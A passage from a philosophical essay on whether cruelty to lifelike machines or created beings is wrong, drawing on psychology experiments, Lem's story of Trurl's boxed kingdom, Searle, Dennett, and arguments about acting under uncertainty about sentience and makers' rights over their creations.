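Gray, Schein and Ward's results don't show whether people would stop objecting to the beating if they really believed that the machine felt nothing. If they would, that would be a problem for Sparrow and Moore, who treat the reaction as a response to the man. The answer depends on whether people imagine a victim and then object, or object first and then imagine the victim, and the results fit either order because both could happen very fast. Ward suggests that people sense that something wrong is happening and infer that there must be someone for it to happen to. If he is right, the objection doesn't depend on the imagined victim, and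 Sparrow can still say that it is about the man. If people imagine the victim first, the objection rests on a mistake.

### How people treat victims who aren't there

In 2013, the psychologist Erin Buckels and her colleagues ran an experiment in which people had to act rather than just read a story. They told 71 students that they were studying tolerance for challenging jobs and asked them to choose one of four unpleasant tasks. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 26.8 per cent chose to kill bugs, 26.8 per cent to help kill them, 33.8 per cent to clean dirty toilets and 12.7 per cent to endure the pain of ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs had to drop live pill bugs named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie into a modified coffee grinder, which made a crunching noise while a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe.

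Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about sadism were more likely to choose to kill bugs, even after the researchers allowed for fear of bugs and sensitivity to disgust. The British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"* (2013) reports that the sadistic students enjoyed all the tasks less than other students did, but among them, those who killed bugs enjoyed themselves more than those who chose another task. The researchers suggest that such people may use cruelty to make up for generally low spirits.

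In a second experiment, 71 students could blast loud noise at an opponent, actually a computer program, that never blasted them. Students who scored high on sadism did so, and only they were willing to do a boring task (crossing out letters in a Latin text) for the chance.

Nobody suffered in either experiment, but the students thought somebody would, so their choices reveal something bad about them. If the sadistic students had known the bugs were safe, some of them might have lost interest. The experiments don't show whether a person who enjoys hurting what he *knows* is a machine has the same trait.

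Slater and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, studied 34 people who knew that neither their victim nor the shocks they gave her were real. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Slater's team replaced the stranger with a computer-generated woman who took a memory test. Participants had to shock her each time she answered wrong. She complained and eventually demanded that they stop.

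Of these, 23 could see and hear her, while the other 11 communicated with her only by text. Those who could see her showed physical signs of stress, and nearly half said they had thought about stopping because they felt bad about what was happening. Six of the 23 stopped before the last of the 20 shocks, while everyone in the text group continued to the end. With such small groups, that difference could easily be chance, but it fits other research. *A murky portrait of human cruelty* (2006) reviews evidence that signs of pain usually discourage cruelty.

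The stress supports Flattery's reply to Nozick, but Kant's argument also depends on people having less sympathy for real people afterwards. Slater's team didn't test this, and a single laboratory session would be a poor way to do so.

### Whether it leads to cruelty with real victims

The largest body of evidence concerns violent video games, whose players hurt and kill characters that they know can't feel anything. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time*, combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. Those who played more violent games became slightly more aggressive than their earlier behaviour would predict. The standardised effect was about 0.11, or 0.08 after the researchers allowed for other differences between players. (On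 this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, combined 28 studies of about 21,000 young people. They found a correlation of 0.06 between aggressive game play and later aggressive behaviour, with smaller effects in the better studies. They think any real effect is negligible and that weak methods produced most of the apparent one.

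The two teams therefore agree quite closely about the numbers but disagree about whether such a small correlation reflects any effect of the games. A correlation of 0.06 means that differences in game play account for less than half of one per cent of the differences in aggression. An effect of that size could still matter if hundreds of millions of people play. But researchers would also find a correlation of about this size if the games had no effect and they had not fully controlled for other influences, such as how closely parents supervise their children.

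Randomised experiments avoid that problem. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (2019), Kühn and colleagues had one group of adults play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* every day for two months, a second group play *The Sims 3*, a game about domestic life, and a third play nothing. The violent game did not make people measurably more aggressive or less empathetic. However, two months is a short time, and the study was too small to rule out an effect as slight as the one in dispute.

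Even a definite answer about games would be hard to apply to the man with the machine, because most players want to win, whereas he wants to imagine agony.

People who abuse animals seem closer to him, and the link with violence is much stronger. Arluke and colleagues (1999), in *The Relationship of Animal Abuse to Violence and Other Forms of Antisocial Behavior*, compared the criminal records of 153 people prosecuted for abusing animals with those of 153 of their neighbours. Of the abusers, 37 per cent had committed a violent crime, compared with 7 per cent of the neighbours. Unlike in the story of Hogarth's Tom Nero, however, the abuse was no more likely to come before the violence than after it. The abusers were also about four times as likely to have committed property crimes, which a habit of cruelty learned on animals is unlikely to explain. Walters (2013), in *Testing the specificity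 postulate of the violence graduation hypothesis*, combined the results of many studies and likewise found that cruelty to animals is linked about as closely to non-violent crime as to violent crime.

The simplest explanation is that some people are generally callous or reckless, which shows in how they treat animals, people and property. If so, the police have good reason to take an interest in people who abuse animals, but preventing the abuse wouldn't necessarily make anyone else safer. In any case, the animals suffer, and a man might become hardened by causing real agony but not by beating something he knows feels nothing.

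Bushman (2002), in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, tested whether people can work off aggression on something they can't hurt, as some think the man's hobby could help him do. He angered 600 students with an insulting assessment of their essays, supposedly from another student. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about their critic, others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and others sat quietly. When they could later blast the critic with noise, those who had hit the bag while thinking about him were the most aggressive, and those who had sat quietly were the least.

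So hitting a punching bag doesn't seem to make people safer, and doing it while brooding on an enemy may make them more dangerous. This is more worrying in the case of a former partner who assaults a replica of you than in the case of a man whose machine resembles nobody in particular. The effect may also depend more on the brooding than on the hitting. Kjærvik and Bushman's (2024) review of 154 studies, *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, found that activities that get people worked up have, on average, almost no effect on anger.

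There is much less research on people who mistreat robots or chatbots. *If it doesn’t have a soul, it doesn’t hurt?* reports a survey of people who behave like bullies towards conversational AI. It suggests they may be rehearsing aggression with few consequences for themselves, especially if they already bully people. But the survey collected all its data at one time, so it can't show whether abusing chatbots leads people to bully others or people who already bully others also abuse chatbots. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* calls the effect of such behaviour on real life unclear.

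Experiments have shown that dealing with a machine can change how people treat one another afterwards. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 1,261 participants, in which those who had worked with an AI system later rated a stranger's work more negatively than those who thought they had worked with a person. The researchers hadn't asked anyone to abuse the AI. This complicates research on abuse, because someone who is unkind after insulting a chatbot might have been just as unkind after a polite conversation with it.

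In an earlier set of experiments, people were less willing to punish a human who behaved unfairly after an algorithm had divided money unfairly. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* points out that nobody in those experiments had dealt with a fair algorithm, so the cause could have been the unfairness or just the contact with a machine. The paper's own experiments separate the two by having participants cooperate, or fail to cooperate, with either a bot or a person before they meet a new human partner. This is the right kind of comparison, though refusing to cooperate in a game is very different from torture.

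A direct test of Kant's argument would randomly assign people to abuse a lifelike machine, treat it well, or have no contact with it, and then track for months how they treat other people. The test would still miss something important, because an experimenter can tell people to hit a machine but can't make them relish the thought of its pain, as the man does. People who already relish it may differ from everyone else before they hit anything.

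## Whether a made being really suffers, and how to act when no one can tell

In the cases so far, the man knew that his machine felt nothing. The owner of a very lifelike machine might not know whether it feels anything, and perhaps nobody could tell him. If it does feel, beating it harms a real victim.

Lem's *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good* is about a case like this. Trurl, a brilliant constructor, comes across King Excelsius, whose subjects have overthrown him and marooned him on an asteroid. Excelsius demands his throne back. Trurl doesn't want to return real people to a tyrant, so he builds Excelsius a new kingdom in a box about three feet long, with cities, armies, informers and control knobs. The king declares martial law. About a minute later, when a year has passed inside the box, he relaxes some of his decrees, and a cry of gratitude rises from the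 box like the squeaking of mice. Trurl goes home pleased with himself, but his friend Klapaucius tells him he has committed a terrible crime.

### Trurl's four defences

Trurl first points out how small the kingdom is. Klapaucius asks how he knows there aren't civilisations a hundred million times larger than their own, and whether theirs would be only a model if there were. He adds that the inhabitants of the box take months to travel from the capital to one of the corners. This is a good answer. An elephant weighs about a million times as much as a shrew, but nobody thinks a trap hurts the shrew a million times less.

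Trurl also says that the kingdom is only a model, but that leaves open whether the suffering in it is real, because a model of something can be an example of it. A model boat that floats is a small boat, although a papier-mâché volcano isn't a small volcano.

Trurl's third defence is that everything in the box happens only because he programmed it, so none of it is genuine. Klapaucius gets him to admit that the tortures and beheadings do take place, as events among atoms, and that these processes organise themselves. In any case, pain is no less real because somebody planned it. A migraine that a researcher induces in a volunteer with a drug is still a migraine. Trurl comes closer to a good argument later, when he says that his subjects sob and fight because he set the parameters that way. If a designer built a groan into a machine, we can explain the groan without supposing that the machine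 is in pain.

Finally, Trurl says that the births and denunciations in the box are nothing but electrons moving. Klapaucius replies that the same is true of Trurl. Both are robots, and Trurl's daydreams consist of circuits connecting and disconnecting. Trurl answers that electrons move in phonograph records too. They are both right, since being made of moving electrons neither rules out suffering nor guarantees it. Klapaucius's reply is more persuasive to a robot than to a human reader, who could say that living cells feel and circuits don't. That reader would need a reason to think the cells make the difference.

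### Whether behaving like a sufferer is enough

Klapaucius then describes a series of dolls. Torturing a crude idol of wood or wax is only a paltry imitation of torture. A sculptor then puts a recording in a doll's belly so that it groans when he hits it. Another doll begs for mercy, and Klapaucius calls it a homeostat, a device that keeps itself in a stable condition. Later dolls weep, bleed and fear death. Once the imitation is perfect, he says, the pretence has become reality.

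Most of these improvements are outward, like tears, which a sculptor could add with a small pump. But a doll that really fears death already has a mind, and Trurl doubts that better imitation would ever produce one. By including that fear in his list of improvements, Klapaucius assumes what he is trying to prove.

His argument depends on a claim he makes soon afterwards, that "a sufferer is one who behaves like a sufferer". He says that nobody can hand you their suffering so that you can weigh it or bite it like a coin.

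This is wrong as a definition. An actor whose character is being tortured behaves like a sufferer but isn't in pain. A surgical patient who wakes up under a drug that paralyses his muscles may be in agony while lying still. Machines can also show the behaviour without the pain. Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, mentions SIM ONE, a robot patient for training medical students that could cough, twitch and go under anaesthetic. Its twitches were no reason to think it was in pain. According to Lem.pl's *A Kingdom in the Box*, the book containing Lem's story inspired the creator of *The Sims*. Players of the game have long drowned characters for fun by removing the ladder from a swimming pool, and few think they have killed anyone.

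Klapaucius is more persuasive if he means that behaviour is our *evidence* of suffering, but it isn't our only evidence. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle gives two reasons why people credit dogs with minds: we can't make sense of what dogs do otherwise, and we can see that they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are. Voltaire was relying on the second reason when he pointed to the dog's organs of feeling. With Trurl's subjects we have only the behaviour, and it is weaker evidence because Trurl designed it to be convincing.

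Trurl did not design all of their behaviour, however. When he and Klapaucius return to the asteroid, they find that the subjects have broken out of the box, built cities, discovered atomic energy and put Excelsius into orbit as a moon. Nobody planned this to convince anyone, so it is better evidence than the sobs. Still, it supports intelligence more than feeling, because Chalmers's Vulcans, who have goals but no feelings, could have built the same cities.

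Klapaucius also demands that Trurl prove that his subjects don't feel. Trurl admits that he can't. He designed the kingdom to make such a proof impossible, because the king would have lost interest in ruling puppets. The lack of proof doesn't show that the subjects do feel, since it would be hard to prove strictly that even a thermostat feels nothing. But Klapaucius can fairly say that someone about to hand a kingdom to a known sadist should be very sure that its subjects feel nothing. Trurl also can't plead ignorance, because he made sure that nobody could find out.

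### Simulated storms and simulated pain

Searle's article argues that a computer can't have a mind just by running the right program. He imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

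He thinks the same is true of pain. In his view, expecting a computer simulation of pain to hurt is like expecting a simulated rainstorm to leave someone wet. If he is right, a programmer could produce perfect sobs and pleas for mercy without producing any suffering.

A common reply is that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer succeeds, because the system he was running might understand something that he didn't. The same problem arises with pain. If he worked through the program of a person in agony by hand, he probably wouldn't feel the agony himself, but that wouldn't settle whether the system was suffering.

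Simulating some things produces the real thing, so the comparison with rain doesn't settle the question either. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. Dennett compares intelligence to respiration. Artificial respiration is real respiration, because respiration is defined by what it does. Pain might be similar if it consists in how a creature registers and reacts to damage. Searle thinks the mind is more like milk, which a simulation of lactation doesn't produce. He holds that brains produce minds because of their causal powers, but he doesn't say what those powers are, so it is hard to tell whether a particular machine has them.

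Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, argues against the same idea by developing an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam claimed, roughly, that we can match the changing states of almost any object, even a rock, to the steps of any program. So if running the right program were enough for pain, rocks would be in pain. Chalmers has replied that a rock doesn't run the program, because it wouldn't have responded correctly to different inputs.

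Searle doesn't deny that a made being could suffer. He says that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that one with a different chemistry might too, so he might not side with Trurl. Trurl calls the kingdom a simulator, but he built it by manipulating atoms, and its inhabitants eventually leave the box and sail boats on real puddles. Characters in a computer simulation couldn't do that. The inhabitants seem to be tiny manufactured creatures, and Searle would need to know how they work before deciding whether they could feel.

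He also partly agrees with Klapaucius about behaviour. He says that if a robot behaved enough like a person, it would be rational to credit it with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. Unlike Klapaucius, he would change his mind on learning that a formal program explained everything the robot did.

### Whether anyone could build pain

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, published two years before Searle's article, Dennett (1978) imagines trying to build a machine that would satisfy a sceptic. He starts with a program that only describes pain. Someone types in that an anvil has fallen on a man's foot, and the program prints that the man is hopping about and screaming. The sceptic says that this leaves out the pain itself, so Dennett adds descriptions of nerve signals and of stabbing, throbbing sensations. The sceptic still isn't satisfied when Dennett turns the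 program into a robot that trembles, whimpers and switches on a light labelled "dull throb" at the right moments.

Dennett next draws a chart of how pain works in the nervous system. Signals from an injury pass through a kind of gate in the spinal cord, then take two routes through the brain. The route that evolved first makes the creature want to escape the pain. The newer one lets it tell where the pain is and what it is like. Both affect the creature's beliefs and desires.

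The chart has no box labelled "pain", and Dennett thinks adding one wouldn't help. Even if the box contained two little men, one beating the other with chains, the pain would belong to the man being beaten and not to the person.

Dennett then imagines someone who works exactly as the chart describes, with no extra ingredient. When this man is injured, he believes he is in pain. He gives in under torture and is glad of an aspirin. Dennett says he wouldn't want to tell the man how lucky he was not to have *real* pain.

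This is the essay's best support for Klapaucius. It makes the supposed extra ingredient look unimportant, since even the man himself wouldn't notice it was missing. But it assumes that functioning in the right way is enough for someone to have beliefs and feel relief, and Trurl would doubt that too.

Dennett bases the claim in the essay's title on another argument, that our ordinary idea of pain is inconsistent. We believe that pain is awful by nature and that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain. Yet the patients on morphine whom Carruthers discusses, like some who have had lobotomies, say that they are in pain but don't mind it. If they can't be mistaken about being in pain, then pain isn't always awful. If our idea of pain is inconsistent, nobody could build a machine that has pain in that sense, but human beings couldn't have it either.

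The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pain describes two replies. One is to say that pain is *normally* awful, which is a small change. The other is that our ordinary idea of pain never included such strict claims. The entry also says that Dennett treated different conditions as the same. Patients on morphine still react normally to sudden pain, although they don't seem to care about their chronic pain, whereas people with a rare condition called pain asymbolia recognise pain but show no distress even when they are cut or burned.

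The inconsistency matters less for cruelty, which concerns suffering. Someone who doesn't mind his pain isn't suffering from it. So a robot designer could ask why a burn distresses most people but not someone with asymbolia, instead of asking what counts as pain. But even a full answer might not show how to produce that distress in something built very differently from a brain.

Dennett also says that our idea of pain is partly ethical and social, so a designer can't supply everything we mean by the word. He is right not to base his argument on this, because if a being's suffering depended on how others saw it, Excelsius could end his subjects' suffering by refusing to sympathise with them. Dennett ends the essay by allowing that someone could in principle build a robot based on a good scientific theory of pain, and says thoughtful people wouldn't kick such a robot.

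### No relevant difference, and gradual replacement

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, don't try to say what pain is. Their main argument is:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them.
2. There could be artificial beings that don't differ from human beings in any relevant way.
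3. So there could be artificial beings that deserve about as much consideration as human beings do.

They propose that only psychological and social differences are directly relevant. What a being is made of matters only if it affects how the being thinks, feels or relates to others. They imagine a society in which some people have manufactured brains without knowing it. If a man discovered that his neighbour was one of them, he would be cruel to start treating her as less than a person.

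Trurl would reject the second premise. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that even Searle allows that some artificial beings could have minds. To refute the premise, someone would have to show that no possible artificial being could be relevantly like us, however it was made, and they know of no argument that shows this. But their argument concerns what they call human-grade artificial intelligence, which they define as having a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. We can use it to decide how to treat such a being, but not to recognise one.

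In their second argument, a surgeon replaces a small part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that contributes to her psychology in exactly the same way. She obviously keeps her rights. If surgeons went on doing this until she was wholly artificial, she would still have the same rights.

They say in a note that this assumes she stays conscious throughout. Searle might object that the artificial parts could copy what her neurons do without producing consciousness. Chalmers had tried to prove this assumption. If half of her brain were artificial and half of her consciousness had faded, she would still say that her toothache was as bad as ever, because the new parts would do the same work as the old ones. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone alert and reasoning well could be so wrong about her own experience.

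It isn't impossible, since people with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. However, their brain damage could explain their mistake, while her brain works just as it did before.

Even if both arguments succeed, they concern only possible beings. Replacing a brain part by part would produce a machine with the organisation of a human brain, but nobody builds robots that way. Schwitzgebel went to see Honda's walking robot, ASIMO, with low expectations, but by the end of the show he thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it in the head. He and Garza nevertheless assume that it has no more capacity for suffering than a laptop. They also note that serious views about consciousness range from the claim that everything is conscious to the claim that only mature human beings are, and only in their more reflective moments. With so much disagreement, there will be machines that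 nobody can confidently classify.

### The Cartesian vivisectors

People have mistaken suffering creatures for machines. The Animals Voice quotes Fontaine's account of the vivisectors at Port-Royal, who he says beat dogs "with perfect indifference" and called them clocks. His memoirs appeared in print only in 1736, decades after the events, so he may be unreliable about the details. But the reasoning he describes is much like Trurl's. The vivisectors took a dog's cry for the noise of a spring, and Trurl thought his subjects' sobs might mean no more than the sound of a phonograph record.

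The vivisectors thought they were following Descartes, but scholars disagree about what he believed. The Animals Voice gives the traditional account, in which he taught that animals feel nothing and was himself a vivisector. He did cut open live animals. In a 1640 letter to his friend Marin Mersenne, he says that animals make the movements that accompany pain in us but don't have pain in the strict sense.

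The philosopher John Cottingham challenged the traditional account in 1978, arguing that Descartes could call animals machines without denying that they feel. Descartes says that animals have sensation, so far as it depends on bodily organs, and he attributes fear and hope to them. Defenders of the traditional account can reply that Descartes may have meant only bodily processes, because he held that conscious feeling requires a soul, which he thought animals lacked.

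In 1649, Descartes wrote to the English philosopher Henry More that nobody can prove that animals think, but that nobody can prove they don't either, because the human mind can't see into their hearts. Descartes counted conscious feeling as thinking, so he was admitting the same thing about dogs that Trurl admits about his subjects. In the same letter, he wrote that his view is kind to human beings because it clears them of suspicion of a crime when they kill and eat animals. But his view couldn't fully clear them if he couldn't prove that animals lack conscious feeling.

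A dog's cry has a mechanical explanation, as the vivisectors believed, and a biologist today could trace it in detail through the dog's nerves and muscles. But the vivisectors were wrong to conclude from this that the dog could not be in pain.

### A 5 per cent chance of a thousand sufferers

The philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between fact-relative and evidence-relative wrongness, which matters for judging the vivisector, also helps when nobody can tell whether a being suffers. Suppose a woman inherits a box like Trurl's. The evidence suggests a 5 per cent chance that it contains a thousand beings who can suffer, and a 95 per cent chance that nothing in it feels anything. One knob sets off a plague that will put each inhabitant through a day of agony, if they can feel. The expected suffering from turning the knob is 5 per cent of 1,000 days, or 50 days.

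If she just wants to watch the plague for fun, she shouldn't turn the knob. The expected suffering is the same as if she were certain to put fifty beings through a day of agony. Even if the chance that they really suffer were only one in a thousand, she would be causing an expected day of agony for a little entertainment.

Now suppose that turning the knob is the only way to keep the power on in a hospital, and that without power 200 patients would certainly spend a day in equal agony. She should turn it, because doing so prevents 200 days of agony and causes an expected 50. If the box turns out to be full, she has caused 1,000 days of agony to prevent 200. On this reckoning, her act was wrong in the fact-relative sense but right in the evidence-relative sense, and nobody could fairly blame her.

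Korsgaard would object to adding up pain across different beings in this way. The 5 per cent figure is also invented. For a real machine, one expert might say 1 per cent and another 40. That disagreement wouldn't matter if the woman only wanted entertainment, but it would matter at the hospital, where she should stop favouring the patients once the chance that the box is full rises above 20 per cent.

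If she owns a hundred boxes of the same design, either all of them contain sufferers or none do. There is a 95 per cent chance that she can do no harm and a 5 per cent chance that she could torment 100,000 beings. If the boxes were independent, she could expect about five to contain sufferers. The expected amount of suffering is the same in both cases, but some people would be more cautious when the boxes share a design, because the mistakes wouldn't average out.

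### If the box is empty

Suppose she sets off the plague for fun, and scientists later find that nothing in the box could have felt anything. She caused no suffering, so on the suffering view her act wasn't wrong in the fact-relative sense. Given what she knew at the time, though, it was still wrong, just as driving home drunk is wrong even if the road turns out to be empty.

It is harder to say that she *wronged* anyone. Some people think you wrong a person by exposing him to a serious risk, even if he escapes unharmed. That might apply if someone had been in the box and the knob had jammed, but if the box was empty, there was nobody to put at risk.

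This gives us another objection to the man who beats his machine. It doesn't apply if the machine is a simple doll, because he can be confident that a doll feels nothing. But if the machine is sophisticated enough for informed people to disagree about whether it feels, he is reckless if he has never wondered about it. It is worse if he has wondered and doesn't care. That is close to what Regan called brutal cruelty, except that he is indifferent to the chance of suffering rather than to suffering itself.

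### Proposals for acting under uncertainty

In 2018, Sebo compared three policies towards beings that may or may not be sentient. We could treat them as if they weren't, treat them as if they were, or give their interests a weight that depends on how likely they are to be sentient. Under these policies, the woman would count 0, 1,000 or 50 sufferers in her box, respectively. The first policy would let her start the plague for fun, and the second would stop her from helping the hospital. Sebo rejected the first. The third seems best in this example, though a simpler rule may be safer for people tempted to choose whatever probability suits them.

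In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo argues that we should give a being some weight if there is a non-negligible chance that it matters. He and the philosopher Robert Long had earlier suggested a threshold of one in a thousand and argued that some AI systems would pass it by 2030. A threshold also lets us disregard very small probabilities, such as a one-in-a-billion chance that a box contains a trillion sufferers. The expected number of sufferers in that box is 1,000, twenty times as many as in the woman's box, yet few people would abandon the hospital for it. But any precise threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and one this low may admit so many beings that it is hard to consider them all.

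The philosopher Jonathan Birch avoids calculations of this kind. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a being a *sentience candidate* if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility. He thinks we should take precautions in proportion to the risk to such beings, and that panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, should help decide what is proportionate, which they can do without agreeing on a number. But panel members may be biased by their own interests, as people who enjoy eating lobster may be when deciding how to treat lobsters.

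Governments can act without proof. In 2021, Birch led a review for the British government on whether animals such as octopuses, crabs and lobsters are sentient. The government then extended its planned law on animal sentience to cover them, though nobody had proved that a crab feels pain.

Birch warns that an AI system trained on human writing can reproduce the ways people express their feelings, whether or not it has any. As with Trurl's subjects, its apparent signs of suffering may result from how someone made it. He therefore thinks researchers need to look for signs of sentience in how a system works, not only in its output.

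Schwitzgebel and Garza advise designers to avoid such cases by creating only beings whose moral status is clear, which is the opposite of what Trurl did. They also advise making a being's appearance fit its status, so that people don't neglect a real sufferer because it looks like a plain box, or make sacrifices for a machine because it is cute. In their example, a robot named ASIMO and a stranger fall overboard, and ASIMO cries out that it is dying. A passenger believes it and saves the robot while the stranger drowns, so treating every doubtful being as a sufferer can also lead to deaths.

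Their advice about unclear cases is sensible but may be hard to follow. If experts can't agree whether a crab is conscious, they may not agree about any sophisticated machine, so designers might have to stop well short of anything lifelike. The advice also comes too late if the being already exists. The woman can leave the plague knob alone, but she still has to decide whether she may unplug the box. When Klapaucius asks Trurl what he will do with the kingdom once he has taken it back, Trurl starts to shout that he will destroy it, then realises what he is saying and stops mid-word.

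## Whether makers may hurt what they made

Suppose the woman had built the beings in her box instead of inheriting them, and knew they could suffer. She might claim rights over them that nobody else has. She could argue that they belong to her, as a chair belongs to the carpenter who made it from his own wood. She could also argue that they owe her their existence, and that if their lives are good on balance, a day of agony still leaves them better off than if she had never built them. Writers have used the argument from ownership to defend the power of God and of fathers, and the argument from debt to defend eating meat.

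### The potter and the clay

The best-known statement of the argument from ownership is in Paul's Letter to the Romans. Paul says that God shows mercy to some people and hardens others, then imagines someone asking how God can still find fault with anyone. He answers that a pot doesn't ask the potter why he made it that way, and that a potter may make one vessel for honour and another for dishonour from the same lump of clay.

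It makes no difference to a pot what the potter does with it. Anyone who can ask Paul's question is unlike a pot in this respect, so the comparison can't show that a maker may hurt a creature that suffers. Paul's defenders can say that he meant only to show how far God stands above people, and that he believed on other grounds that God is just, but this defense relies on claims about God and doesn't extend to makers in general.

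John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, made the idea part of a theory of property. In his *Two Treatises of Government*, he holds that people own themselves and their labour, and that they come to own unowned things by working on them. He also says that people are God's property because he made them, and that they should last as long as God pleases, not as long as other people please. He infers that nobody may harm anyone else. So he uses the maker's rights mainly to protect people from each other, though the argument doesn't protect them from God.

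Locke then had to explain why parents don't own their children. His opponent Robert Filmer had argued that fathers have unlimited power over their children, and *A Critique of Nozick's Comments on Parental Obligations and Children's Rights* points out that Locke's own theory of property seems to support Filmer. Locke replied that parents don't really make their children. He thought a maker has to understand and control every part of the process, as Andersson (2007) explains in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*. Locke challenged any father who thought he had done this to list the parts of his child's body and say what each one is for.

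Andersson, following Nozick, objects that this test is too strict, since a farmer who doesn't know how a seed becomes a cabbage still owns the cabbage. The test would also let an engineer own a creature if he designed every part of it and knew what each part did, while denying parents the same right over their children. It is hard to believe that children are free only because their parents don't understand embryology.

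### Why making a person does not make him property

In 1989 Susan Moller Okin, an American political philosopher, raised the problem against Nozick, whose theory of property descends from Locke's. She argued that if people own whatever they produce with their own bodies and labour, mothers own their children. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* calls the view that children are their parents' property *proprietarianism*. Okin wanted to show that Nozick's theory led to this view, which she did not hold herself.

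Andersson thinks Okin could have gone further. Fathers help to produce children too, and it isn't obvious why the parents' ownership should end when the child grows up. Everyone has parents, so if that ownership never ended, nobody would own himself. Someone who doesn't own himself doesn't own his labour or what he makes with it. A man who says he owns a creature because he made it therefore has to explain why his parents don't own both him and the creature.

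He could say that a person who can run his own life belongs to himself, whoever made him. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues similarly that the work of saving an accident victim or capturing a slave gives no one a property right in that person, because the person already has a claim to govern himself. Simmons thinks the same is true of the work of raising children. But this answer protects every creature that can run its own life, including one that an engineer built.

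In *The Science of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant likewise denies that parents may treat a child as a thing they have made. They may not destroy him as if he were their property, or abandon him to chance. Kant argues that we can't understand how a physical process could produce a free being, so we should think of the parents as having brought a person into the world without his consent. This obliges them to make him content with his situation as far as they can. In a footnote, Kant admits that it is also hard to see how God could create free beings, since God's first act would seem to settle everything they did afterwards. A designer who planned all his creature's behaviour might use this difficulty to argue that the creature isn't free and that he may therefore treat it as a thing.

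Kant and Simmons both leave out dogs, which can suffer but can't plan their lives. But the argument from ownership can be answered without either of their replies. A breeder may own a dog because he bred it, yet he still may not torture it. The *Animal Welfare Act 2006* applies to an animal's owner as it does to anyone else. Owning something usually gives a person the right to decide who uses it, but that doesn't mean he may do anything he likes to it. The carpenter may burn his chair because burning it doesn't hurt the chair. So even if a maker owns his creature, ownership alone doesn't justify hurting it.

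### What a creature owes for its existence

The argument from debt is harder to dismiss, because the maker can admit that his creature isn't a mere thing. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a man who spends $1,000 to build a robot with human intelligence and feelings, and $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, he decides he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that it deserves to go on living as much as he does. He calls it an ingrate and says it owes him its life and should be thankful for the time it has had.

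A rancher could defend killing a steer in the same way. The steer has led a happy life on green hills, and the rancher would never have bred it if he hadn't planned to sell the meat. A happy life that ends in slaughter seems better for the steer than no life at all.

Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with a story about a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather spend their money on a boat. They can't easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. They say they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying for him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza think switching off the robot is more like killing this boy than like killing the steer, though they admit they aren't sure how well the rancher's argument works.

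Nozick imagines a country that limits the number of children each couple may have. A couple who have reached the limit ask to have one more, whom they will eat at age three, or perhaps twenty-three. They point out that the child won't exist unless the authorities agree. Nozick answers that once a person exists, he has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims. He thinks animals may have claims too, though perhaps weaker ones. He also asks whether, if everyone else lost the taste for meat, animal lovers would have to force themselves to keep eating it so that farmers would go on breeding cattle.

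These stories show that hardly anyone would accept the argument when it is applied to a child, but they don't show what is wrong with it. One problem is that it rests on a mistaken view of gratitude. A lifeguard who pulls a man out of the sea gives him all the years he has left. He owes her thanks, and perhaps some help if she is ever in trouble, but she has no right to break his fingers ten years later.

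Ana and Vijay also make the wrong comparison when they weigh eight years of life against no life at all. By his ninth birthday the boy already exists, and giving up the boat wouldn't undo his birth. They are choosing between killing him and letting him live.

A defender of makers might reply that we should compare laws instead of single acts. If makers could do as they pleased, they would make more creatures, most of which might be glad to be alive. However, creatures tortured under a lax law have a complaint against it, whereas creatures never made because of a strict law don't exist to have one. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Many philosophers disagree and think it is good to add happy lives to the world. To defend the lax law, they would still need to show that nobody would create happy beings without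 permission to torture them.

### A child conceived for sale

In a more puzzling version of the argument from debt, the child couldn't have existed without the treatment he complains of. Gregory Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), imagines a couple who sign a binding contract with a wealthy man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave, in return for $50,000. The child suffers in slavery but has a life worth living.

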